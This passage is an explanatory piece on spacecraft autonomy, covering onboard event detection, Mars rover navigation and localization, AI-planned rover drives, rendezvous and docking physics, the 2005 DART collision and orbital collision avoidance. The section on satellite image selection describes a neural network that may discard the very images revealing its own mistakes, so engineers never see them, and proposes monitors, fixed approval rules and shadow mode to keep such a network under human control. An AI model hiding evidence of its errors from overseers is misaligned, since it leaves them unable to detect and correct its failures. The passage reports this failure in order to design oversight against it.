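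A plan made on the ground can also go out of date. NASA's four Magnetospheric Multiscale satellites must lower the high voltage in some instruments while crossing the Van Allen belts, zones of trapped radiation around Earth. Controllers schedule this weeks ahead from a prediction of where the belts will be. NASA's *New Onboard Capability to Enable Autonomous Spacecraft Operations* describes one crossing in which the scheduled commands left the voltage up because a belt had swollen after a change in space weather.

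An onboard program called MEDOS detected both crossings on that orbit. It weights several measurements using rules that specialists wrote, then combines them into a level of confidence that a particular event is happening. It needs no training data, and people can see why it reached its conclusion. MEDOS raised a flag to switch off the high voltage, but NASA does not report that anything acted on it. The flight is therefore better evidence that MEDOS can detect events than that it can control a spacecraft's response to them.

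A satellite avoiding clouds has much shorter useful warning. Notebookcheck describes one that tilts to photograph the ground 500 km ahead and checks the picture on board for clouds. If the sky is clear, it tilts back and takes a detailed image. Otherwise it skips the image, saving storage and transmission time. It moves over the ground at roughly 7 km/s, so it has about 70 seconds to do all this. A mistake affects only one picture, so the decision is easy to delegate.

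### Choosing rocks and driving between them

AEGIS is software that lets a rover choose what to study while it waits for instructions from Earth. It finds rocks in a picture, ranks them by features that scientists have specified, such as brightness or size, and points an instrument at the best one. Its developers reported in 2017 that AEGIS had picked the most wanted kind of material on Curiosity more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent for pointing without it. Perseverance began using AEGIS with its SuperCam instrument in 2022. The Curiosity figure may not apply to Perseverance, since the geology and the instructions differ.

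Driving exposes the machine to more risk. On Perseverance, people choose the destination and AutoNav finds the way. Its cameras build a three-dimensional map, and the planning software, ENav, checks for hazards up to about 15 m ahead, according to Landymore in *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. ENav considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 m of the rover, and ranks them by travel time and roughness, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). Calculating whether the wheels and belly would clear the ground is computationally intensive, so ENav does it for only a handful of top-ranked paths. If that calculation took half a second per path (an invented figure), checking all 1,700 would take about 14 minutes, and checking five would take 2.5 seconds.

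The calculation accounts for wheel slip by enlarging the area each wheel might touch. IFLScience's *Sol 1540 NASA Releases Video Of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive On Mars* quotes ENav's developers, who credit these features and faster image processing with a tenfold increase in average daily driving distance over earlier rovers. By October 2024, Perseverance had driven about 90 per cent of its distance autonomously. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* puts the share for Spirit and Opportunity at about 5 per cent.

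On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 m in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, its longest distance in one Martian day (sol), according to *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover. It averaged only about 1.6 m per minute, but nobody on Earth had to approve any of the drive along the way. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance's total distance reached 45.22 km after about five and a half years, just passing the 45.16 km that Opportunity covered in almost 15 years.

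Percentages of distance do not show how often a rover stopped early or chose a poor path, and they show little about its science. In *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, Verma (2026), chief engineer for robotic operations at JPL, writes that two months before setting the record, Perseverance was about 200 m short of it, a distance it could cover in a single drive, and then stayed to study old rocks.

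Engineers have meanwhile changed the limits within which AutoNav plans, which the rover could not have done itself. Based on thousands of simulations, they raised the maximum allowed tilt to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 cm. They also added tables of expected slip, so the model now partly accounts for soft ground.

### A rover that no longer has to ask where it is

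By early 2026, uncertainty about its position limited the Perseverance rover more than obstacles did. The rover tracks its movement by comparing successive pictures, and the small errors add up to as much as 35 m on a long drive. A safe corridor 100 m wide then shrinks to 30 m, and the rover may end its drive early even though the ground ahead is safe. Experts on Earth have to match its panorama to orbital pictures and send it the correct position, which can take a day or more.

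Mars Global Localization does the matching on board in about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 cm, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). With that accuracy, the same corridor is 99.5 m wide. The rover first used the system in regular operations on 2 February 2026. In tests on pictures from 264 earlier stops, the system found the right position every time, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.1 per cent.

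The software runs on a commercial processor that the rover once used to talk to the Ingenuity helicopter. The chip is more than 100 times as fast as the main computers but has no special protection against radiation, so the software repeats the calculation and a main computer checks that the answers match. In testing, the answers kept differing by a harmless millimetre. Engineers traced the difference to about 25 damaged bits in the memory, which the software now avoids. Repetition cannot catch a mistake in the orbital map, because every run uses the same map.

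JPL claims the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without contacting Earth. Uncertainty about its position no longer limits how far it can drive, but energy, daylight and the region people have approved still do.

### The drives that generative AI planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that JPL had generated on Earth using Claude, a family of generative AI models made by Anthropic. Normally, human planners study the terrain and place waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover takes up new instructions.

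The models can process images as well as text. According to NASA, they used pictures from orbit and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the plan to Mars. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

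NASA's account doesn't mention any corrections to the plan or say how much time was saved. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives both, though Anthropic has an interest in how the story sounds. According to that article, JPL first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. The model built the path from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers reviewed the result and made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images had, so the drivers divided the route more finely there.

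Anthropic also reports that the engineers expect this method to halve route-planning time. It doesn't give the hours before and after, or say whether the estimate includes time spent preparing the data and reviewing the plan.

The two accounts differ slightly. NASA writes that the AI worked from the same imagery as human planners and without their input on the route. According to Anthropic, the AI had not seen the ground-level images, and people changed the route because of them. If so, the human reviewers corrected for something the simulation may not have been able to detect. A digital twin can show whether commands are valid and where they would take the rover on a given map, but it cannot reveal a ripple that is missing from the map.

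JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover comparing possible paths for itself during the second drive, as it does on routes planned by people, so the generative AI did not steer. Mars Global Localization, which involves no generative AI, did change what the rover may do alone, because the rover can now continue where it used to wait for an answer from Earth.

Two good drives are little evidence of reliability, especially because people had corrected the plans. In October 2026, Verma said the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to propose routes.

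### AI agents that look after other AI

On some satellites, a neural network selects which images to transmit. When conditions differ from its training data, it may discard the images that would have revealed its mistakes. For example, if the network doesn't recognise an unusual flood, it deletes the pictures of it, so engineers on the ground never see them.

*Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI agent to manage a network that selects which images a satellite keeps. The satellite always keeps some images chosen without the network. If simple monitors detect something odd, the satellite keeps more of these images and starts the agent, which looks for the cause and proposes a response. Fixed rules, not the agent, decide whether to approve the proposal and which version of the network may control image selection. People on the ground label the evidence and retrain the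 network. The new version first runs in shadow mode or with restricted powers, while the old one remains available.

In a case study using existing disaster images, the system delivered 14.3 per cent more critical observations than a purely rule-based alternative with the same transmission limit. It has not flown. The fixed rules also depend on good test images, because a network that still misses unusual floods can pass if the images contain none.

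### AstroForge's mission without commands

AstroForge, a US company that wants to mine asteroids, promised in a statement of 22 September 2026 that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft will "complete its entire mission after separation without a single command from the ground" (quoted in Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The spacecraft's autonomy software, Solo, is to run first in shadow mode on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2. In June 2026, AstroForge announced in *We Built the Spacecraft* that DeepSpace-2 was assembled and due for launch in the last quarter of the year. The company's claims about Solo's performance therefore still describe plans.

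The claim that Autonomy-1 would be first needs qualifying, because Sputnik 1 also took no commands in orbit in 1957. But Sputnik 1 was automated rather than autonomous, since it only had to transmit until its batteries ran out. Autonomy-1 would have to pursue a goal and deal with surprises.

AstroForge's Odin probe lost reliable contact with Earth soon after launch in February 2025 and never completed its mission. A spacecraft that could recover unaided might survive such a failure, but if it takes no commands, its owners cannot help when the recovery software is at fault. In 2025, Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge* counted clear information for operators among the marks of successful flight software. Autonomy-1's operators may receive that information but be unable to respond to it.

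Shadow mode can show whether Solo runs on the real computer with real sensor data, whether it decides in time, and how often it disagrees with the controllers. Shadow mode might also expose a deadlock like Remote Agent's. Engineers still have to judge each disagreement, because the controllers may be wrong, as the planners of the radiation-belt crossing were.

It cannot show what would have followed from Solo's decisions. Suppose Solo would start an engine burn ten minutes late. The controllers start it on time, and Solo's next decision begins from the orbit their burn produced, so nobody learns whether Solo would have detected and corrected its error or made it worse. A flight without an emergency also doesn't show how Solo would handle one.

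Even if Solo made 1,000 independent decisions on DeepSpace-2 without a serious error, it could still make about three such errors on an equally long second mission, with nobody to correct them. AstroForge could learn more by letting Solo carry out some reversible actions on DeepSpace-2, such as pointing a camera, while controllers can still step in.

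## Approaching, docking with and grasping another spacecraft

Unlike a rover, a spacecraft near another one in orbit cannot stop and wait for instructions. At an altitude of 400 km, both craft travel at about 7.7 km/s, and if one stops firing its thrusters, it may drift towards the other along an unintuitive path. Designers have to know where that path leads before they let software make decisions near another spacecraft.

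### From far approach to capture

Engineers call the visiting craft the chaser and the craft it visits the target. ADRAS-J, a satellite built by Astroscale Japan, went through most phases of a visit in 2024. Its target was a Japanese rocket's upper stage that had been in orbit since 2009. According to Astroscale (2024), the stage is about 11 m long and 4 m across and weighs about 3 tonnes.

ADRAS-J launched in February. On 9 April, several hundred kilometres from the stage, it began to navigate using only the direction to the stage, and eight days later it was within several hundred metres. On 23 May it came within 50 m and took pictures from a fixed position. Later it flew around the stage and tried to reach the point where a follow-on mission, ADRAS-J2, is to start capturing the stage.

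The table shows a typical division of authority for a mission that goes all the way to capture.

| Phase | Who gives the go-ahead | What triggers an abort |
|---|---|---|
| Far approach, down to a few kilometres | People, who plan or approve the large burns | Excessive fuel use, a missed burn, a poor estimate of either orbit |
| Hold point | The chaser stops by itself; people release it | Drifting out of a permitted box, disagreement between sensors |
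| Inspection, often a fly-around | People, after checking the chaser at a hold point | Wrong distance or orientation, loss of a sensor |
| Final approach, the last tens of metres | People, at the last hold point | Leaving the approach corridor, excessive speed, losing sight of the target |
| Contact | People, as part of the go-ahead for the final approach | Misalignment just before touching |
| Capture | The chaser closes its latches or gripper; people approve what the joined craft do next | Failure to latch, as long as letting go is still safe |

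ESA notes that people used to be in the loop for close operations such as dockings and the Space Shuttle's satellite retrievals. Orbital Express, a 2007 US military experiment, delegated much more. *DARPA’s Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly* (Cowing, 2007) reproduces Boeing's log of a test in which the chaser, ASTRO, backed 10 m away from the target, NextSat, and returned to capture it. Engineers gave the command to begin and then only watched, which Boeing called "Autonomy Level 4" on its own scale. But ASTRO had to wait at 10 m until set conditions for communication were met.

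The target's owner should also have a say, and fragments from a collision could hit other operators' satellites. Reesman and Rogers, in *In Your Space*, propose modeling industry-wide standards on the International Space Station's strict rules for visiting spacecraft. They want the United States to define keep-out zones, how much ground controllers should intervene, and procedures for telling other operators when something goes wrong.

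### How a chaser moves relative to its target

The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations describe the chaser's motion as seen from the target. They use axes that are fixed to the target and turn as it orbits. The x axis points away from Earth, the y axis points in the direction of flight, and the z axis points out of the plane of the orbit.

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + aₓ

ÿ = −2nẋ + a_y

z̈ = −n²z + a_z

One dot marks a speed and two dots mark an acceleration. The terms aₓ, a_y and a_z are the accelerations from the chaser's thrusters, and all three are zero while it coasts. The remaining symbol, n, is the rate at which the target circles Earth, in radians per second:

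n = √(μ/r³),

where μ is 398,600 km³/s², a constant that expresses the strength of Earth's gravity, and r is the distance from Earth's centre. At an altitude of 400 km, r is about 6,771 km and n is 0.00113. One orbit takes T = 2π/n, which is about 5,545 seconds, or 92 minutes.

The term 3n²x pushes a chaser above the target further up and one below it further down, because gravity weakens with height while the centrifugal effect of the turning axes grows. The terms 2nẏ and −2nẋ also come from the turning of the axes and bend the path of a moving chaser, much as a ball rolling across a merry-go-round seems to swerve. The term −n²z pulls the chaser back towards the plane of the target's orbit, so it swings from side to side once per orbit.

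The equations leave out air drag and hold only when the target is in a circular orbit and the chaser is close to it. Banker and colleagues therefore include a maximum distance from the target among the safety limits for their simulated chasers.

Suppose a chaser is waiting at the target's height, at a position y₀ along the orbit, but its forward speed is wrong by v. If it coasts, the equations give

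x = (2v/n)(1 − cos nt)

y = y₀ + (4v/n) sin nt − 3vt.

After a full orbit, the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0. The chaser is back at its old height, but its position along the orbit has changed by −3vT. With an error of 1 cm/s, that is 3 × 0.01 × 5,545, or about 166 m. The minus sign means that a chaser flying too fast ends up further back, because the extra speed lifts it by up to 4v/n, or 35 m, and a higher orbit takes longer to complete. A chaser flying too slowly drops lower and ends up further ahead.

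### Passive safety and abort burns

Suppose the chaser is 166 m behind its target and moving away from it at 1 cm/s when all its thrusters fail. Over the first ten minutes, the gap widens by about 4 m as the chaser sinks. The chaser then starts to catch up from below, and one orbit after the failure it has climbed back to exactly the target's position.

A trajectory is passively safe if it avoids a collision even when all thrusters stop working. A chaser that moves away from its target for the first ten minutes can still drift back and hit it later, so designers have to calculate the drift for many hours ahead and include the likely errors in speed.

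One remedy is to have the chaser corkscrew around the line along which it might drift. Under the equations, it can swing up and down, and from side to side, once per orbit. If each swing reaches 60 m from the line (an invented figure), and the chaser is furthest to the side whenever it is level with the target, it always stays 60 m from the line. A speed error of 1 cm/s moves it at most 35 m up or down, so it keeps at least 25 m of clearance as long as the equations hold.

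A final approach can't be passively safe all the way, because the chaser is supposed to touch the target. In the earlier time budget, a craft covered the last 20 m at 0.1 m/s. If its thrusters failed at the start of that stretch, it would rise by about 4.5 m before it reached the target. It might just clear a small satellite, but it would hit a large one. Within some distance of the target, safety therefore depends on an abort burn, which requires working thrusters.

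The size and direction of that burn affect whether the chaser clears the target. If the chaser aborts at 20 m with a burn that leaves it backing away at 0.1 m/s, it retreats by about 42 m, sinks, and passes 144 m below the target some 20 minutes after the burn. But if the burn leaves it backing away at only 1.2 mm/s, it drifts 20 m forward over the next orbit and returns to the target. Astroscale prepared several types of abort manoeuvre for ADRAS-J to suit its position and direction of travel.

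Weak thrusters make all this harder. Otter Pup 2, a 40 kg satellite built by the US company Starfish Space, is to dock using only ion thrusters, which accelerate charged particles and produce very little force. It carries two (Rosenstein, 2025, *Starfish Space announces plans for first commercial satellite docking*). Assuming each produces a thousandth of a newton, the satellite would need 100 m to stop from 0.1 m/s, compared with half a metre in the earlier example. From 0.01 m/s it would need only 1 m, so a chaser with such weak thrusters has to approach very slowly.

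### Keep-out zones and what can be guaranteed

A keep-out zone is the region around a target that a chaser must not enter by accident. *JERG-2-026*, the Japanese space agency JAXA's safety standard for satellites that service others in orbit, allows the zone to have any shape that encloses the target and accounts for the expected trajectory and the accuracy of the attitude information. The standard is meant to prevent new debris, which protects the public. It expressly excludes loss of the mission itself, leaving the operator to decide how much of that risk to take.

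Chasers also need a speed limit. Banker and colleagues describe a limit of ν₀ + ν₁ρ, where ρ is the distance to the target and ν₀ and ν₁ are constants chosen by the designers. With ν₀ = 0.05 m/s and ν₁ = 0.001 per second (invented figures), the chaser may fly at up to 0.25 m/s when it is 200 m away, but only 0.06 m/s at 10 m. A separate safety filter can enforce limits like these on a learned controller.

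A chaser's position is never known exactly, so a safety guarantee has to cover everywhere it might be. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Down, Plaks and colleagues, 2026) describes how onboard software can work this out. NASA's CAPSTONE 02 mission, planned for launch in late 2027, is to use the method while two small spacecraft practise rendezvous in an elongated orbit around the Moon. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations do not apply there, so the software calculates numerically how small deviations from the target's path will grow.

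The method surrounds the chaser's predicted position with an ellipsoid that contains its true position with 99 per cent confidence. The software checks that this ellipsoid would stay outside a spherical keep-out zone around the target for the next 48 hours if the chaser only coasted. In three dimensions, 99 per cent confidence means the ellipsoid extends √11.345, or about 3.37, standard deviations in each direction. To use invented figures, if the standard deviation is 30 m and the keep-out zone has a radius of 100 m, the predicted position has to stay at least 201 m from the target.

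Every burn adds uncertainty, which according to Down and colleagues is a main factor in how close the CAPSTONE 02 craft can safely come. Their software uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the error when it plans burns, including abort burns. It relies on convex optimisation, as rocket landings do, so the solver can reliably report when no burn meets the limits. The chaser can then stay on a path already known to be safe.

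The guarantee covers only a chaser that is coasting, so it would not hold if a thruster stuck open. The software also checks only at separate moments and assumes that small deviations grow proportionally. Most importantly, it needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. A chaser that is 130 m from its estimated position, with a stated error of 5 m, can pass every check and still hit the target.

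### Targets that help and targets that don't

A chaser spacecraft's options at close range depend on the target. An uncooperative target may lack markers, a data link, GPS receivers, laser reflectors and a docking mechanism, according to JAXA (2024). Many targets have some of these. NASA's Swift observatory, which a company tried to rescue in 2026, could still control its attitude and communicate with the ground, but it had no fixture for another spacecraft to grasp.

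In a cooperative docking, the target holds still and its docking port guides the two craft into line. Both can report whether the latches have closed. The target can also switch off its attitude control at contact so that it doesn't push back against the chaser. With an uncooperative target, the chaser has to choose a part strong enough to grip and tell from its own sensors whether it has hold of the target.

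To stay in front of a chosen point on a tumbling target, the chaser has to circle the target at the rate the target turns. This requires an acceleration of ω²r, where ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and r is the distance. At 10 m, a target turning at 3 degrees per second requires 0.027 m/s². A chaser whose thrusters can provide only 0.01 m/s² can follow a target turning at up to about 1.8 degrees per second at that distance. It could instead approach along the axis of rotation, if there is something to grasp there. ADRAS-J had an easier case because its target, a rocket stage, was hardly rotating.

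Banker and colleagues cite a proposal to touch a tumbling target repeatedly to slow its rotation before capture. Each touch slows the target a little but requires another approach without a collision.

Docking can be dangerous even when the target is designed for it. The Mir space station was built to receive visiting spacecraft, but a supply ship collided with it in 1997.

### What an arm does to its own spacecraft

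On the ground, a robot arm is bolted to the floor. In orbit, when the arm swings one way, the spacecraft that carries it turns the other way, as it does when a reaction wheel speeds up. In a simplified case, with the arm's joint at the middle of the spacecraft,

base rotation = −J/(I + J) × arm rotation,

where I is the spacecraft's moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned), J is the arm's moment of inertia about the joint, and the arm's rotation is the angle through which the joint moves.

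Suppose a 3 m, 30 kg arm with a moment of inertia J of about 90 kg m² is mounted on a spacecraft with a moment of inertia I of 360 kg m² (all figures are invented). If the joint turns by 60 degrees, the spacecraft turns back by 12 degrees, and the arm ends up pointing 48 degrees from where it started. Its tip misses the intended place by about 0.6 m. The cameras and antenna on the hull turn with the spacecraft and may no longer point at the target or the ground station.

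Moving the arm slowly gives the reaction wheels time to hold the hull still, though it doesn't change this angle, because the ratio is the same at any speed. Another option is to plan the arm's path to account for the hull's turning. Casasco lists combined control of the platform and its robotic parts among the functions such missions need.

### How contact pushes the target away

Nothing holds the target in place, so contact can push it away. Suppose a 500 kg chaser touches a 3-tonne rocket stage at 2 cm/s and bounces off without losing energy. The stage moves away at 6 mm/s, the chaser recoils at 14 mm/s, and the gap grows by 2 cm every second. If the gripper takes two seconds to close, the part it was meant to hold is 4 cm farther away. Designers therefore use soft joints that absorb some of the impact, or fingers that enclose the part before they touch it.

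An off-centre push also makes the stage rotate. If the chaser pushes sideways against an 11 m stage, 5 m from its centre, the same bounce sets the stage rotating at about 0.1 degrees per second. Within a minute, the rotation alone moves the contact point by about 0.6 m. A second attempt is therefore harder than the first, and the pose that people approved is out of date.

Once the chaser has gripped its target, its thrusters have to move 3,500 kg instead of 500, so the pair accelerates only a seventh as much as the chaser did alone. The centre of mass also shifts. A controller tuned for the chaser alone may react too weakly or start the pair swinging. An ESA study completed in 2023 found that software could use noisy measurements to work out the inertia of a servicing satellite and its arm, and how fuel sloshes in the tanks. In 2026 ESA began developing guidance and control for craft whose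 mass properties change in this way.

### The point of no return

Before contact, a chaser spacecraft can back away if there is almost any doubt, so the decision to abort is easy to delegate. Once one finger of its gripper has hooked the target, either backing away or closing the gripper further could tear off a panel or set the target tumbling, and the chaser can't safely wait in that position.

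People on the ground cannot make that decision in time. In the earlier time budget, they needed 62 seconds to call off a docking, while a bounce and a closing gripper take about two. They have to decide beforehand, at the last hold point, where they can still study pictures of the part to be grasped and check the target's rotation and the gripper. Their go-ahead should cover both the approach and the contact, including when the chaser must let go. For example, they might require the chaser to release the target if the latches have not closed within five seconds, but to keep hold once two of three have closed.

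After a firm capture, there is usually time again for people to decide where to take the joined craft. In the last test of Orbital Express, ASTRO caught NextSat with its robot arm, then docked the two craft after controllers briefly stepped in to align the docking ports (Clark, 2007, *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end*).

### Failures in flight

| Flight | Closest distance | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
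|---|---|---|---|
| DART, 2005 | Collision | Wrong velocity, an unsafe rule for changing sensors, collision avoidance that used the same bad data | Perception and decision logic |
| Orbital Express, May 2007 | 10 m when it aborted; docked later | Sensor computer failed | Hardware |
| ADRAS-J, June 2024 | About 50 m | Unexpected attitude error | Attitude control; detailed cause not published |
| ADRAS-J, November 2024 | About 15 m | Unexpected attitude error relative to the stage | Unknown |
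| Remora, 2025 | About 1,250 m | Nothing reported | None |
| Otter Pup 2, by November 2026 | 25 m | Nothing reported; docking still to come | None so far |
| LINK, 2026 | 12 to 15 km | Power switches and a thruster valve failed | Hardware |

DART is the only one of these flights that hit its target by accident. NASA launched it in April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could approach another without help from the ground. (A later NASA probe, also called DART, was designed to hit an asteroid and did.) The 2005 DART's target, a satellite called MUBLCOM, was cooperative and carried laser reflectors and a GPS receiver. DART could not receive commands, which its designers thought appropriate for a test of autonomy.

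NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the failure to a GPS receiver whose velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 m/s. Whenever the software's estimate of the spacecraft's position differed too much from the measurements, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the receiver's data. The wrong velocity then corrupted the new estimate, and the cycle repeated about every three minutes, long enough for a 0.6 m/s error to shift the estimated position by about 108 m.

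The software was supposed to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 m/s. But late in development the team had changed the gain, which determines how much a new measurement counts, like K in a Kalman filter, and had not tested the change properly. The original, higher gain would have stopped the cycle. The team had also never installed a correction for the known receiver fault, and its tests used a simulated receiver that measured velocity perfectly.

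Up to this point, DART's perception failure had mainly wasted fuel, but a rule about its close-range sensor turned the failure into a collision. The sensor at first gave only the target's direction. It was to start giving the distance as well once DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 m in radius, located 200 m behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so the sensor never supplied the distance. It kept supplying the direction with growing accuracy, and the software steered straight at the satellite.

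DART's collision-avoidance function switched on 83 seconds before the spacecraft hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s. The function used the same navigation data as the guidance. At impact, the software calculated that DART was 130 m away and receding at 0.3 m/s. If DART flew at 1.5 m/s throughout those 83 seconds, it was about 125 m away when the function switched on. A gentle deceleration of 0.01 m/s² would have stopped it in 113 m, so the function had enough time to prevent the collision but was using incorrect data.

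Delegation failed here because three safeguards were missing. A rule that started the distance readings whenever the sensor had a clear view of the reflectors would probably have prevented the collision. A collision-avoidance function with its own distance sensor might have prevented it too. People on the ground had noticed the navigation trouble hours earlier, and an uplink would have let them call off the approach. The sensor itself was not to blame. Howard, Heaton and colleagues report in *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor* that ASTRO carried one of the same type two years later, when Orbital Express made the first fully autonomous US rendezvous and capture.

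### Aborts that worked

ASTRO also had a serious fault on 11 May 2007, when the computer that processed its sensor data failed while the spacecraft was holding position 10 m from NextSat. Its fault protection immediately sent it towards a hold point 120 m away. The two craft then drifted several kilometres apart, partly because ASTRO lost track of NextSat at distances longer than the test had allowed for.

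The machine made the decision that was needed within seconds. There was time for people to make the others, and they spent days on the recovery. They brought a backup sensor computer into use and worked out a trajectory back to NextSat. ASTRO flew the last part and docked without any input from the ground.

ADRAS-J aborted twice in a similar way. Its fault protection checks for problems with the spacecraft and with its distance to the stage. It orders an abort manoeuvre only if it finds a problem when the distance is below a threshold, because further out there is time for a milder response. In June 2024 ADRAS-J was about a third of the way around the stage, at a distance of 50 m, when an unexpected attitude error triggered an abort. Astroscale announced in July that it had identified the cause, but did not say what it was. JAXA (2024) confirmed that ADRAS-J completed two fly-arounds at about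 the same distance on 15 and 16 July, under JAXA's safety standard.

ADRAS-J reached 20 m on 17 July and about 15 m on 30 November, where it lined itself up with the part that ADRAS-J2 is meant to grasp. It held that position until another attitude error triggered an abort, before it reached the point where a capture would begin. In December 2024 Astroscale (2024) was still investigating the cause. The company counts the abort as evidence that its safety measures are robust. That is fair for the decision to back away, but the November attempt did not show that ADRAS-J2 can stay aligned for longer and at a shorter distance, as it will need to.

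### Closer with less equipment

Newer missions try to do the same with small craft and few sensors. In the Remora mission, software from Starfish Space steered a Mira spacecraft, made by Impulse Space, to within about 1,250 m of an older Mira. Starfish Space and Impulse Space (2025) describe this as the first fully autonomous rendezvous with a single light camera. The whole control loop, from pictures to thruster firings, ran on board. The target offered little help because degraded communications had ended the active phase of its mission in 2024, according to Bergin in *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space*.

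Remora tested little beyond the far approach. A Mira is about the size of a dishwasher. Through the camera from the earlier pose example, an object 1 m wide would cover about 2.4 pixels at 1,250 m. The software could track its direction but not its orientation, and a one-pixel error would change the apparent distance by hundreds of metres. At such ranges, a chaser usually has to infer the distance from how the target's direction changes as the chaser manoeuvres.

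In July 2026 the same Mira approached a third one in steps, from about 820 m down to 200 m, according to Wall's *2 private spacecraft zoom within 650 feet of each other*. Starfish Space took part, but Wall does not say how much of the approach the software controlled.

Otter Pup 2 launched in June 2025 to dock with a D-Orbit spacecraft, but GeekWire reports that this plan fell through for undisclosed reasons. Its new target is ElaraSat, a satellite owned by the Australian company Gilmour Space. Starfish Space announced in October 2026 that Otter Pup 2 had come within 25 m of ElaraSat. The docking attempt was still to come in early November, according to *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* (Wall, 2026).

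The original D-Orbit target had no docking port, so Starfish Space designed a capture device that clings to a surface by electrostatic attraction, with an electromagnet as a backup. A device that releases cleanly would delay the point of no return, because a poor first contact need not leave a gripper finger caught in the target. Starfish plans to dock and undock several times. But contact can still push the target away, and Otter Pup 2's thrusters are too weak to do much about that quickly.

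### When the hardware fails first

Several spacecraft broke down before their software could make any of the difficult decisions. A thruster failure kept Otter Pup 2's predecessor from docking, and the larger Otter 24C was lost in 2026, before its first rendezvous, when an error in its fault protection turned off its radio.

Katalyst Space built LINK to save NASA's Swift observatory, which was sinking towards the atmosphere because of strong solar activity. Katalyst signed a $30 million contract in September 2025 and launched LINK on 3 July 2026. LINK was to grasp Swift with three robot arms and raise its orbit.

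About a week into the flight, a switch in the reaction wheels' power supply failed, and the team changed the software and its procedures to work around the fault. About two weeks later, a thruster valve stopped responding and LINK began to spin, and then another power switch failed. *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (Smith, 2026) quotes Kieran Wilson, who led the mission at Katalyst, as blaming the failure largely on the loss of the reaction wheels. The electric thrusters still worked and all three arms unfolded, but *LINK spacecraft gets close to NASA's Swift Observatory* (Dinner, 2026) reports that LINK never came closer to Swift than 12 to 15 km.

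LINK therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its software could have captured Swift safely, but it does show how much a capture depends on ordinary parts. Without reaction wheels, LINK would have had to use thrusters to steady its hull against the motion of its arms while a few metres from Swift, relying on a valve that had already failed once.

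## Avoiding collisions in crowded orbits

Most close passes in orbit are accidental, unlike a chaser spacecraft's approach to its target. Accidental passes have become so frequent that SpaceX lets its Starlink internet satellites dodge other objects without human approval.

### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

To find close passes, called conjunctions, a US Space Force squadron compares the trajectories that operators predict for their satellites (ephemerides) with its catalogue of other objects. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues write in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that the squadron does this every eight hours and sends a warning message for each conjunction. The message gives the predicted position and velocity of both objects at closest approach, and how uncertain these are.

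The operator then calculates the probability of a collision. Two satellites on crossing orbits can pass each other at more than 10 km/s, so the encounter is over in an instant, and all that matters is how far apart they are sideways. In a simplified case where the uncertainty is the same in every sideways direction,

P ≈ (R²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²).

R is the distance between the objects' centres at which they would touch, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the combined position error. The formula works if R is much smaller than σ.

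Suppose R is 5 m and the satellites are predicted to miss each other by 200 m. With σ = 100 m, the first factor is 25/20,000, or 0.00125, and the second is exp(−2), or 0.135. The probability of a collision is therefore 0.00017, or 1.7 in 10,000. In its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses Starlink, SpaceX (2026) gives the industry's usual threshold for a manoeuvre as 1 in 10,000 and its own as 3 in 10 million. The probability here is above both thresholds, so the satellite would manoeuvre under either. The table shows how the probability changes if only the quality of the tracking changes.

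| σ | Computed probability | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.3 in 10 million | No | No |
| 100 m | 1.7 in 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 km | 0.12 in 10,000 | No | Yes |
| 10 km | 1.2 in 10 million | No | No |

The satellite stays on course in both the top and bottom rows, but for opposite reasons. At 40 m, the tracking is good enough to show that the objects will almost certainly miss. At 10 km, it is so poor that the other satellite could be almost anywhere, so the calculated chance of a collision is small. With R = 5 m and σ above about 350 m, the calculated probability never reaches 1 in 10,000, even if the predicted miss distance is zero. The lower threshold works at larger values of σ, but it too becomes unreachable once σ exceeds about 6.5 km. SpaceX also uses the miss distance itself as a trigger, which helps when the probability is uninformative.

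Understating tracking uncertainty is just as dangerous. If the true σ is 100 m but an operator claims 40 m, the computed collision probability is nearly 6,000 times too low. SpaceX complains that some operators publish uncertainties that are too low, and that others publish paths their satellites cannot physically follow. Kelso and Kuciapinski (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Limitations for Conjunction Assessments*, warn that many users have trusted the US government's conjunction data without question.

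### Analysts and onboard software

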